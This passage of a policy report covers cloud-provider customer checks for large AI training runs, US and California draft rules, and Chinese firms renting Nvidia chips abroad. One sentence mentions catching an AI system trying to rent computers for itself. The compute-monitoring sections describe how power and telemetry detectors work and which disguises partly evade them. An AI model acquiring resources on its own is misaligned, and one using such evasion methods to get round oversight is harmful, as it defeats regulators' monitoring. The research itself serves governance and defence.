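In 2024 the two joined six other researchers to write *Governing Through the Cloud*, which extended the idea from the customer's identity to the training run. Heim and colleagues offered the proposal as a concept for debate and said parts of it needed more work before any government could adopt it.

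### Checks above a compute threshold

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the checks would apply only to customers that used more than a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of models would have qualified at the time. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a leading AI laboratory or about as much as one. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, and could lower it if better algorithms allowed dangerous models to be trained with less compute, or raise it if society learned to cope with them.

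A customer above the threshold would have to supply the documents a bank asks for, such as proof of incorporation and a list of directors. It would also have to name everyone who owned at least a quarter of the company or substantially controlled it, with their nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. If Arcee's run had been above the threshold, the owner of the B300s it used would have had to ask Prime Intellect who was going to use them.

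Some customers add capacity gradually and cross the threshold late. The provider would set warnings for these customers, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks.

The provider would also report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim suggest signs of risk such as strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a place on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US exporters may not supply without a licence. Another sign is a request for far more compute than the leading models normally take, though this is weak evidence of bad intent because any large laboratory planning its next model could make the same request. Egan and Heim also wanted the checks to catch an AI system trying to rent computers for itself.

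A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, make spot checks and fine providers that ignored it. Banking history suggests that the fines matter. US banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

### Four roles for a provider

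Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Suppose a company asks to rent 20,000 H100s for five months, enough for about 10²⁶ operations, and the law requires developers to notify the government before a run of that size.

As a securer, the provider guards the building, updates the machines' basic software and separates the company's machines from those of other customers, to prevent theft of the half-trained model. Heim and colleagues thought such measures, combined with good practice by the customer, would stop opportunistic thieves but probably not hackers working for a government. As a record keeper, the provider logs who rented the 20,000 chips, for how long, and how heavily they used them. If the model later causes serious harm, investigators can use these records to find out who trained it.

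Verification takes more effort. A company might say it is training several small models, which the law would not cover. The provider then compares this claim with what the chips appear to be doing and asks for evidence if the two do not match. As an enforcer, the provider refuses to switch on the machines until the company proves it has notified the government. Later, the provider can slow or pause the run, or close the account.

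Providers already keep records and close accounts, and Heim and colleagues rated both as highly feasible. But a provider could not block one model without disrupting the customer's other work, because it would have to inspect code or data to recognise the model. Providers would also need supervision, especially those that own part of a developer. Heim and colleagues suggested spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licenses.

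The executive order of October 2023 required reports from developers but did not specify how anyone would verify them. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the Commerce Department had also drafted identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The White House rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Before the run begins, the provider learns a lot from the order for 20,000 H100s, which specifies the type and number of chips and the network between them. Hardly anyone but an AI developer needs such a cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats thousands of chips running for many days as a sign of large-scale training, but calls size a poor guide for checks between countries, where a single operator may control everything in the data center.

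A customer can hardly falsify the number of chips or hours on its bill, because the provider supplies the chips and records how long they are used.

The provider also meters the data that enter and leave the cluster. During a large training run, the chips exchange little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot service receives questions and sends answers all day. Traffic between servers shows which machines are working on the same job, and its pattern partly reveals how the developer divided the work. Traffic inside a single server is less useful for telling training from inference (using a finished model), according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because neighboring chips share the work in both.

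Training and inference also differ in how they use power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load, with thousands of chips running at or near full power for days or months, while the power used for inference rises and falls at random. Training chips also tend to reach peak power at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers, in which operators had about 21 percent spare room to connect more machines to the same power supply if the machines ran inference, but only about 3 percent if they ran training.

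The most detailed signals come from the chips' own counters, which record how busy the processor and memory are. The provider usually needs its own software on the server to read these counters, so on bare metal it can monitor only the network and the power supply. It may therefore lack these readings for the large laboratories, which matter most.

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already collected much of this information to make their services run better. None of it directly shows a model's training text, design or purpose.

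### From chip-hours to an upper bound

As with Arcee's run, a provider can multiply the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed to get an upper limit on the compute. For the company with 20,000 H100s, the total would reach the warning levels and the 10²⁶ threshold on these days, depending on the speed that the provider assumes:

| Assumed speed of each chip | 50% of threshold | 80% of threshold | Threshold |
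|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of full speed | day 72 | day 116 | day 145 |
| 16-bit arithmetic at full speed | day 29 | day 46 | day 58 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at full speed | day 14 | day 23 | day 29 |

The top row is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary run, and the bottom row is the upper bound. After 29 days, the provider can't rule out that the company has crossed the threshold, although at ordinary efficiency the company would have reached only a fifth of it. The 8-bit row applies because the executive order covered operations on whole numbers as well as decimals.

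A customer that has used fewer than about 14 million H100-hours cannot have performed 10²⁶ operations, whether in one run or across all its work with that provider. At ordinary efficiency, reaching that number would take about 69 million H100-hours. If a customer's usage falls between these two figures, the provider has to ask questions or look at other signals. The customer's total also includes failed experiments and test runs, and Egan and Heim noted that a developer may use two to four times as much compute as the final run takes.

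In an example from Heim and colleagues, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent of full speed. Those chips would actually perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and 38,000 would be enough for 10²⁶. A provider that relied on the example would look for larger orders than such a run needs.

A cloud provider already has the chip-hours, and a power meter would do little to narrow its estimate of the amount of compute. Every operation takes energy, but how much depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage, so very different amounts of arithmetic can produce the same reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100, whose peak speed ranges from 19.5 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit format to 624 trillion in an 8-bit one. In the worst case,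 power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's whole capacity in the format the operator had declared. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format.

### Telling training from other work

A company could rent 20,000 H100s to answer its users' questions and cross the threshold without training anything. Researchers have therefore tried to detect training from its physical traces. They have also tested how well their methods work when a customer tries to disguise training as other work.

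Power meters are better at detecting a large training run than at measuring how much compute it uses. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a rhythm in the electricity use of a whole data center. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so power use rises and falls with each cycle. The researchers simulated five-minute recordings and wrote software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of recordings without a large run. The meter needs only two readings a second.

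If one in every hundred five-minute recordings of power use set off a false alarm, a data center that never trained a large model would have about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days by combining the recordings from each whole day. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the day-long test caught 87 percent of the disguised runs. In a small experiment, that disguise also forced the developer to use 93 percent more compute for the same result. The researchers had no recordings from a real data center, so all the power data were simulated. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

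Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took real measurements, but from a single chip, an H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the software updated the model's parameters. They then recorded training runs disguised in four ways, and tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier recognised at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, until the researchers added a special rule for it. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

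Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the experiment closest to a cloud provider's position, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Using data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier could distinguish training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the classifier. Its accuracy was only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguises it had not yet seen. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or better, which is encouraging because every large run uses many chips.

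Their classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. Suppose a provider has 100 large customers, of which five are training models and 95 only run finished ones. The classifier would probably flag all five and three of the others, so more than a third of the customers it flagged would not be training. Older classifiers identified the type of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, and Heim and colleagues had similarly thought that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if every mistake led to a report to a regulator.

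Rahman and Tajdari assumed that a cloud customer does not control the server's operating system, but on bare metal the customer does. Their largest machines also had only eight chips. Until somebody tests these methods on a working cluster of thousands of chips, a provider that gets a positive result would be wise to ask the customer about it first and report it only if the answer is unconvincing.

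### What needs the customer's cooperation

Some laws might depend on facts that don't show up in power use or network traffic, such as whether a developer trained on biological data or ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing could help check such facts. Many modern processors, including the H100, have a protected mode that keeps the provider from seeing the customer's code and data. The chip can also produce a signed statement about what ran there. A customer could use this statement to prove, without handing over the model, that it had run the safety test. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully tried such proofs in commercial use.

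*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another design, in which a sealed device at the edge of the data center computes a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of everything that goes in or out and stores it with the time. If an inspector later has doubts, the operator must show that the work it declared matches the stored hashes. The inspector does not have to read all the traffic, but an operator that has lost its records or refuses to show them cannot resolve those doubts.

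*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses taps that record random samples of the data flowing to and from the chips, including the small programs the chips run. These would reveal more, and developers would like them less. Installing taps on the links between individual chips would be very difficult. Installing them between servers would be easier but would reveal less.

Power readings also become more informative with cooperation. Under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work, the amount of computing an operator could hide from a meter fell from 116 percent of capacity to about 6 percent. The chips' own readings could be useful even on bare metal if the hardware protected and signed them. Rahman and Tajdari made that a condition for monitoring anyone who controls the machine's software,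 but Kimpson and colleagues wrote that this protection did not exist yet.

### Confidentiality

Cloud providers promise their customers privacy, and some sell services that make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Developers guard their methods closely and might leave a provider that monitored them on a government's behalf.

Heim and colleagues replied that billing and network records already exist, that the scheme concerns a few large companies and not the general public, and that a provider could report a customer only when it had good grounds to suspect a violation. This answers the objection fairly well for code and training data. But compute records can be sensitive too, as Anthropic's warning about its cloud providers shows. Heim and colleagues also accepted that detailed readings from the chips might reveal information about the customer's data.

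As part of the identity checks, Egan and Heim would have providers collect the home addresses and nationalities of a company's owners and look at the foreign ties of its directors. Collecting this personal information may cause trouble abroad, since the European Union's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans well enough. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers report to the customer's own government, which could then share some of the information with Washington.

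### Cost and the ageing threshold

Critics of customer checks often point to costs such as the estimated $40.7 billion that financial companies in the United States spent on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected the cost for cloud providers to be low because so few customers would cross the threshold and the providers that could serve them are among the richest companies in the world. That is plausible for Amazon, but a neocloud has fewer staff to spare, and Heim and colleagues warned that new duties could keep smaller companies out of the market and strengthen the hyperscalers.

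The cost of the checks depends on the compute threshold that triggers them. As algorithms improve, models trained below a fixed threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. But there is also a reason to raise it, because as developers spend more on compute, more of them cross the threshold, including some whose models are ordinary by then.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) wanted governments to be able to halt the training of very powerful models. Their main worry was that algorithms would improve, so they proposed that a panel of experts regularly revise the compute threshold using broad tests of ability. If a new model matched the best earlier one with half the compute, the panel could halve the threshold. They did not want the tests themselves to be the trigger, because a test can only find dangers its designers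 thought of. They also wanted a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

This would keep the threshold tied to what models can do, but it would gradually undo the argument that the proposal affects few customers. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost a little over $30 million at Nebius' list price, and far more companies can afford that than can afford a run of 10²⁶. Egan and Heim left it to other safeguards to deal with dangerous models that need little compute.

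### When training looks like inference

The scheme was easiest to defend when developers used most of their compute for a single long training run. A model can now give better answers without further training if it uses more compute on each question. Developers also use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so for much of the time the chips do the same work as they would for a chatbot service. The experiments on recognizing training did not include ordinary reinforcement learning, so the accuracy they reported may not apply to it.

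*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Providers could instead count all of a customer's chip-hours, which set an upper limit on the size of any training run, without having to classify the work. But a popular chatbot would cross a threshold for total compute just by serving its users. The provider would already know that this customer was large, and would still have to ask what the chips were for.

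### Several providers and several countries

Each provider sees only its own share of a customer's compute, so a developer could split a large run among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues thought this was a less serious problem than it sounds. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to avoid reaching it at any of them. Few providers have clusters that large, and splitting the work slows it down. The argument is weaker for runs only slightly above the threshold, and it does not cover training outside commercial clouds on scattered machines connected over the internet.

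Providers could add up a customer's training across their clouds by sharing information, but competition law may prevent this, because it restricts what competitors can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim pointed to a joint statement in which the US competition authorities allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks, and to a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Rahman and Tajdari pointed out that adding up training this way also works only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

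In 2023 the United States was in a good position to act first because US companies owned most of the world's estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for a large training run. But Egan and Heim feared that checks in only one country would eventually drive customers to countries without them. They wanted an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common rules against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that do not apply them.

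Heim and colleagues considered a tougher version, in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that required their cloud providers to carry out the checks. A country with no chip industry would have a strong reason to join. They cautioned that this could hurt American chip makers and would work only as long as the United States and its partners made the best chips.

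## Draft US rules on customer identification by cloud providers

A cloud provider that questions its customers may lose them to one that doesn't, so the law probably has to require checks like those Egan and Heim proposed. Between 2021 and 2024, the US Commerce Department and the California legislature each drafted such a requirement, but neither took effect. The federal version covered all foreign customers, even someone renting a single small server. California's covered both American and foreign customers, but only those who used enough compute to train a very large model.

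### From hackers to AI developers

The draft federal rules began as a measure against foreign hackers, who rent American servers to steal data or attack infrastructure, then move to other rented servers before investigators can get the records. To make this harder, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, on January 19, 2021. The order, which does not mention AI, gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

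The department missed the deadline by two and a half years. It asked for public comments in September 2021 but still had no proposal when Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, in October 2023. Under that order, cloud providers would also have to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

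Both presidents based these cloud provisions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden told Congress that he was taking further steps to address a national emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. Using emergency powers avoided a vote in Congress, but it tied the rules to foreign threats, which is largely why the draft left American customers alone. It also meant that a later president could withdraw the instructions by signing a new order.

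The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft published that January, combined the two orders.

### Which providers and which customers

The federal draft applied to every US company that offered IaaS, with no minimum company size or amount of compute. BIS defined IaaS broadly enough to include free trials, virtual servers, bare metal and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure is a core group of cloud providers, and the upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, although BIS thought most of those did not sell cloud computing.

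The draft did not count foreign subsidiaries of US providers as US providers. Companies had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Trump's order, and BIS agreed. This could have become a large gap, because the draft probably would not have applied if an American cloud company's Singapore subsidiary owned a data center and rented it to a Chinese developer. A subsidiary that only sold time on its parent's machines might have counted as a foreign reseller.

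A provider would first have to find out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were "US persons", which meant citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the country. As in Egan and Heim's scheme, a beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer or had substantial control over it. If they all were US persons, the rest of the rule did not apply. Prime Intellect, for example, would only have had to establish that Arcee and its owners were US persons.

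The ownership test made it harder for foreign customers to hide their identity by using an American company. If a Chinese developer set up a subsidiary in Delaware, the provider would still have to ask who controlled the subsidiary.

### What the provider had to collect

The text of the rule, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces, lists what a provider would need from a foreign customer before opening an account:

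- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
- for a company, the country whose law it was organized under and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with the date and time of each login (the provider would have to keep adding to these)

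Trump's order had also called for national identification numbers. BIS dropped them because it thought verifying them would be too much work and was not needed to establish identity.

Each provider could choose its own way of verifying the details, with or without documents, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. It would also have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account because the checks had failed. It would have to keep the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

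Most of this information would have stayed with the provider until an investigator asked for it. Each year, the provider would have sent the Commerce Department a certificate with the number of customers, the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify, a list of foreign resellers, and a description of the tools it used to detect large training runs. A provider with a good program against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but it would still have had to report training runs.

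### Resellers

American resellers had the same duties as the companies whose machines they sold, though they could adopt the larger company's program instead of writing their own. BIS had no direct authority over foreign resellers, so it made the US provider responsible for them. The provider could sell only to foreign resellers that ran a similar identification program, and it had to give the department a copy of any reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

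These terms addressed the main weakness of long rental chains, in which the company that can switch off the chips knows only its direct customer. The provider would still have had to rely on the reseller's honesty. A provider in Virginia can read the written program of a reseller in Malaysia, but it would have trouble finding out whether the reseller's staff followed it.

### Reports on training runs

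A provider would have to report a deal with a foreigner that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, such as finding software flaws or writing deceptive messages. The duty would apply if the provider had "knowledge" of such a deal, which included being aware that one was highly probable and willfully avoiding the facts.

BIS planned to define such a model later by publishing technical conditions, which might include an amount of compute, and to update them as the technology changed. Until then, Biden's order provisionally defined it as a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in one data center with very fast links and a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

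The requirement for a fast cluster is odd because a developer could have avoided a report by training more slowly. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, a cluster would need about 50,000 H100s to qualify, so a developer could have trained on 20,000 for five months instead.

The draft gives several examples of deals that a provider would have to report. In one, an American cloud company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits, which it has reason to believe the developer will spend on a model of this kind. In another, the planned model is too small to require a report, but a change during training makes it large enough. If an American company trains the model for a foreign client in someone else's data center, that company would have to report the deal, and the data center's owner would not.

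The provider had 15 days to send its report. A foreign reseller also had 15 days to report to the US provider, which then had to pass the report on within 30 days of the deal. If the department asked further questions, the provider had another 15 days to answer.

Suppose a foreign company rents 60,000 H100s, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days at ordinary efficiency. If it signs the contract three months before the machines are ready, the department learns of the run long before it starts. If it is already renting the chips and then decides to train a large model, the report could arrive two weeks into the run, or a month if a reseller is involved. Follow-up questions might take up most of the remaining time. The company would not have to wait for permission in either case.

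The report would contain the customer's identity details, an estimate of the number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the model of chip. A provider could get or estimate all of these from its own contract and billing records. But the provider would also have to describe how the developer protected the finished parameters from theft, and list any serious security breaches in the last four years. It would have to ask the customer about both and could do little to check the answers.

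### Barring customers and countries

The draft would let the Commerce Secretary bar US providers from serving a particular foreign customer or reseller, or anyone in a particular country, or set conditions on that service. The Secretary would first have to consult other departments, including State, Defense and Homeland Security, and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A ban would last up to a year, and the Secretary could extend it.

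The Secretary could impose a ban only with reasonable grounds to conclude that a customer had a pattern of using American servers for cyberattacks, or that a country had a significant number of such customers or of resellers that served them. Training a large AI model was not sufficient grounds. A Chinese laboratory that carried out no cyberattacks could have rented chips under this draft if it gave its name and other rules allowed the deal.

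A ban would also have been slow to take effect. BIS said in its introduction to the draft that these measures would take effect after 30 days, but under the rule itself providers had at least 180 days to comply, and even the 20,000-chip run would be over by then.

### Objections and costs

BIS received 21 comments when it first asked for views in 2021, before AI was part of the plan. Most commenters who discussed identity checks supported them in general, and many wanted providers to keep records on a wide range of services. Others doubted the checks would work, since a capable hacker can invent an identity. Commenters also expected high costs and conflicts with European privacy law, and some thought foreign customers would move to foreign clouds if the US government could bar them from American ones.

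Many providers would have had to change a lot. Commenters reported that providers normally asked new customers for an email address and a way to pay, with no standard beyond that. BIS therefore let each provider design a program to suit its size and risks. In *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, the law firm Steptoe warned that the Commerce Department could find a program inadequate even if it met every specific requirement, because it did not address the particular risks of that provider's business.

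In 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked BIS to delay the reports on AI training until allies had agreed to similar rules. Their *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. There is a good case for delaying the reports, because a foreign developer that wanted to avoid being reported could rent from a provider in Europe or Asia. But few providers outside the United States could supply 50,000 chips in 2024, so the Commerce Department would have missed some useful reports while it negotiated.

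BIS expected the checks to be cheap. It estimated that writing an identification program would take a manager 80 hours and cost $9,440, and that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. It assumed each provider would have to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. That range seems reasonable for a neocloud, but much too low for Amazon or Microsoft, where anyone can open an account in minutes. At BIS's rate, a provider with a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on checks, though it would presumably automate most of them.

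Almost all of that money would go on checking customers who could never train a large model. Those checks made sense for catching hackers, who need only a server or two, but were wasteful for monitoring AI training. Requiring identity checks only above a compute threshold, as Egan and Heim had proposed, would have avoided most of the expense.

### After the revocation of Order 14110

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he removed the presidential instruction behind the reports on training runs and the checks by foreign resellers. The identity checks still had one, because they came from Trump's own 2021 order, which he left in place. Biden had also built on that order in his last week in office by again amending the rules on the cyber emergency, according to the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The department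 could therefore have finished a shorter rule covering only identity checks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, does not seem to have tried to finalize the rule. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three priorities for BIS, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud rule is not among them, but the list covers only the most important plans, so this does not prove that the department had given up on the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still classes it as proposed. By December 2026, almost three years after the draft was published, there was no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal, so the draft remained without legal force.

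BIS returned to customer checks in November 2026, this time under export law. Its new rule requires chip suppliers to ask who uses certain foreign data centers (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

### California's computing-cluster clause

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, mainly concerned developers, who would have had to write safety plans for their largest models and be able to shut them down. It would also have put duties on anyone who operated a "computing cluster". The bill defined this by almost the same test as Biden's order, requiring very fast links and a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

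The clause applied whenever a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant mainly a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using compute worth more than $100 million at market prices. The operator would have to obtain the customer's identity, payment method, contact details and business purpose, and then assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have to confirm the details and repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute again.

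The California bill's list of payment details, including the cryptocurrency wallet, matches the one in Trump's 2021 order almost word for word. But the bill did not require providers to identify who owned the customer, so a shell company with a bank account and a plausible purpose could have passed the check.

Operators would also have to log the internet addresses a customer used and the time of each login, keep records of their checks for seven years, and give them to the state's attorney general on request. They would not have to report anything unprompted, so the attorney general would first need a reason to ask. Fines would be up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. That limit is about a thirtieth of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at Nebius' list price.

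Finally, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down all the machines a customer was using to train or run models. Cloud providers can already do this, and the bill set no conditions for when they should. The requirement's main effect would probably have been to make operators prepare for a shutdown, for example by deciding who could order one and making sure their contracts allowed it.

The trigger had two practical problems. Almost any cluster is "sufficient" to train a covered model if the customer keeps it long enough, and the bill gave no time limit. The price condition was also unstable. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million H100-hours, so it would cost less than $100 million if the price of an H100 fell below about $1.45 an hour. The price on one-year contracts was $1.70 in October 2025. If it had kept falling, a run over the compute threshold could have dropped out of the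 rules just because chips had become cheaper to rent.

### Domestic customers

The largest difference between the two drafts was that California's covered American customers. American companies trained most of the models that came near 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and the federal draft mostly exempted them. SB 1047 would have required a provider to ask an unknown start-up in Texas what it was renting 50,000 chips for, but the federal draft would not have, as long as the start-up and its owners were American.

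| | Federal draft (January 2024) | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign customers, and US customers with foreign beneficial owners | All customers |
| Identity check begins | When a customer applies for an account | When a customer uses enough compute to train a covered model |
| Owners of the customer | Provider identifies them | No requirement |
| Resellers | US resellers have the same duties, and US providers answer for foreign ones | No separate rule |
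| Records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years |
| Reports to government | Within 15 days, for large training runs by foreigners | Only if the attorney general asks |
| Cutting off access | Secretary can bar customers or countries over cyberattacks | Operator must be able to shut down a customer's machines |
| Result | No final rule | Vetoed |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people would use the models. He did not discuss the cluster clause, so we can infer little from the veto about whether he would have accepted customer checks alone. But his first objection also applies to the checks, because they would have started at the same threshold.

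### Laws that put the duty on developers

Since then, California and New York have passed laws that regulate AI developers but don't require cloud providers to identify customers or report training runs. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest of them must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It has no version of the vetoed bill's cluster clause. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also puts its duties on large developers.

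The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach with a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

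A developer can answer most of these questions better than a cloud provider can. It knows the model's size, training text and safety test results, and it can add up the compute it used across several clouds and its own data centers. Rules for developers also cover companies such as Google that train on their own machines.

A regulator that hears only from developers has to trust them or investigate. A developer that wants to avoid the rules can understate its compute or not report it. The AI Act also applies mainly to models that reach the European market, so a company elsewhere that trained a dangerous model for its own use might never have to notify anyone. A cloud provider would have the contract and a record of the chip-hours used from the first day, whatever the developer planned to do with the model.

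A regulator could check what developers report against what cloud providers report. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may calculate its training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and cloud providers have roughly the same figures for billing. Biden's order did not set up such a comparison for most runs, because American developers were to report on themselves while cloud providers were to report on foreigners. Owners of very large clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power, but not who was using them.

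### How far the comparison with banks holds

The law firm Fenwick compared the federal draft to financial regulation in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, and the resemblance is close. American banks also run a "customer identification program", and rules against money laundering use a similar ownership test of 25 percent or substantial control. But banks check their American customers too, whereas the draft required cloud providers to verify only foreign ones. A foreign customer could therefore easily deceive a provider with the help of one cooperative American.

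The reports on training runs resemble a bank's reports of large cash transactions more than its reports of suspicious activity. A US bank reports a cash deposit of more than $10,000 whether or not anything seems wrong. A fixed threshold spares the provider from having to accuse a customer of anything or guess its intentions. But cash is easier to count than training compute, and the bank does not need to know whether the money could be used to cause harm. Under the federal draft, a provider would have had to judge whether a planned model would meet technical conditions that the department had not yet written.

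Banks must not tell customers that they have reported them for suspicious activity. Under the draft rules, a cloud provider could not have kept its reports secret, because it would have had to ask the customer how the model was protected. A dishonest developer would learn from the question that the government was about to hear of its training run, and could finish quickly or move the run elsewhere.

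Money laundering involves many transactions, and a system that catches only some of them is still useful, but missing even one AI training run could be serious. However, only a handful of customers worldwide rent enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations. An official could review each customer individually, which no bank regulator could do with cash deposits.

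## Chinese developers and rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Until November 2026, the restrictions covered who bought the chips and where they went, but not who used them over a network. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Data centers in Southeast Asia increasingly served such customers, according to Business Standard. Even if BIS had finished the draft federal identity checks, they would have missed many of these rentals because they covered only American cloud providers and their resellers.

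The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wrote in May that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States as well, but much less is known about that. Carnegie thought the companies most likely preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

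### Carrying the data out and the model back

In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Sending the data over the internet could have taken months. The engineers had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it. If each server had eight chips, a common number, they had about 2,400 chips, slightly more than Arcee used for Trinity Large.

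The engineers were probably carrying images or video in their suitcases, which take up far more space than text. Text alone could probably have been sent over the internet. The 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, for example, come to about 70 terabytes at four bytes each, and a connection of one gigabit per second can carry that in a week.

The finished model is much easier to move. At 16 bits per parameter, a model the size of Trinity Large takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on one drive. Controls on shipping chips do not keep such a model out of China.

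### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta, Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal traced how the chips got there.

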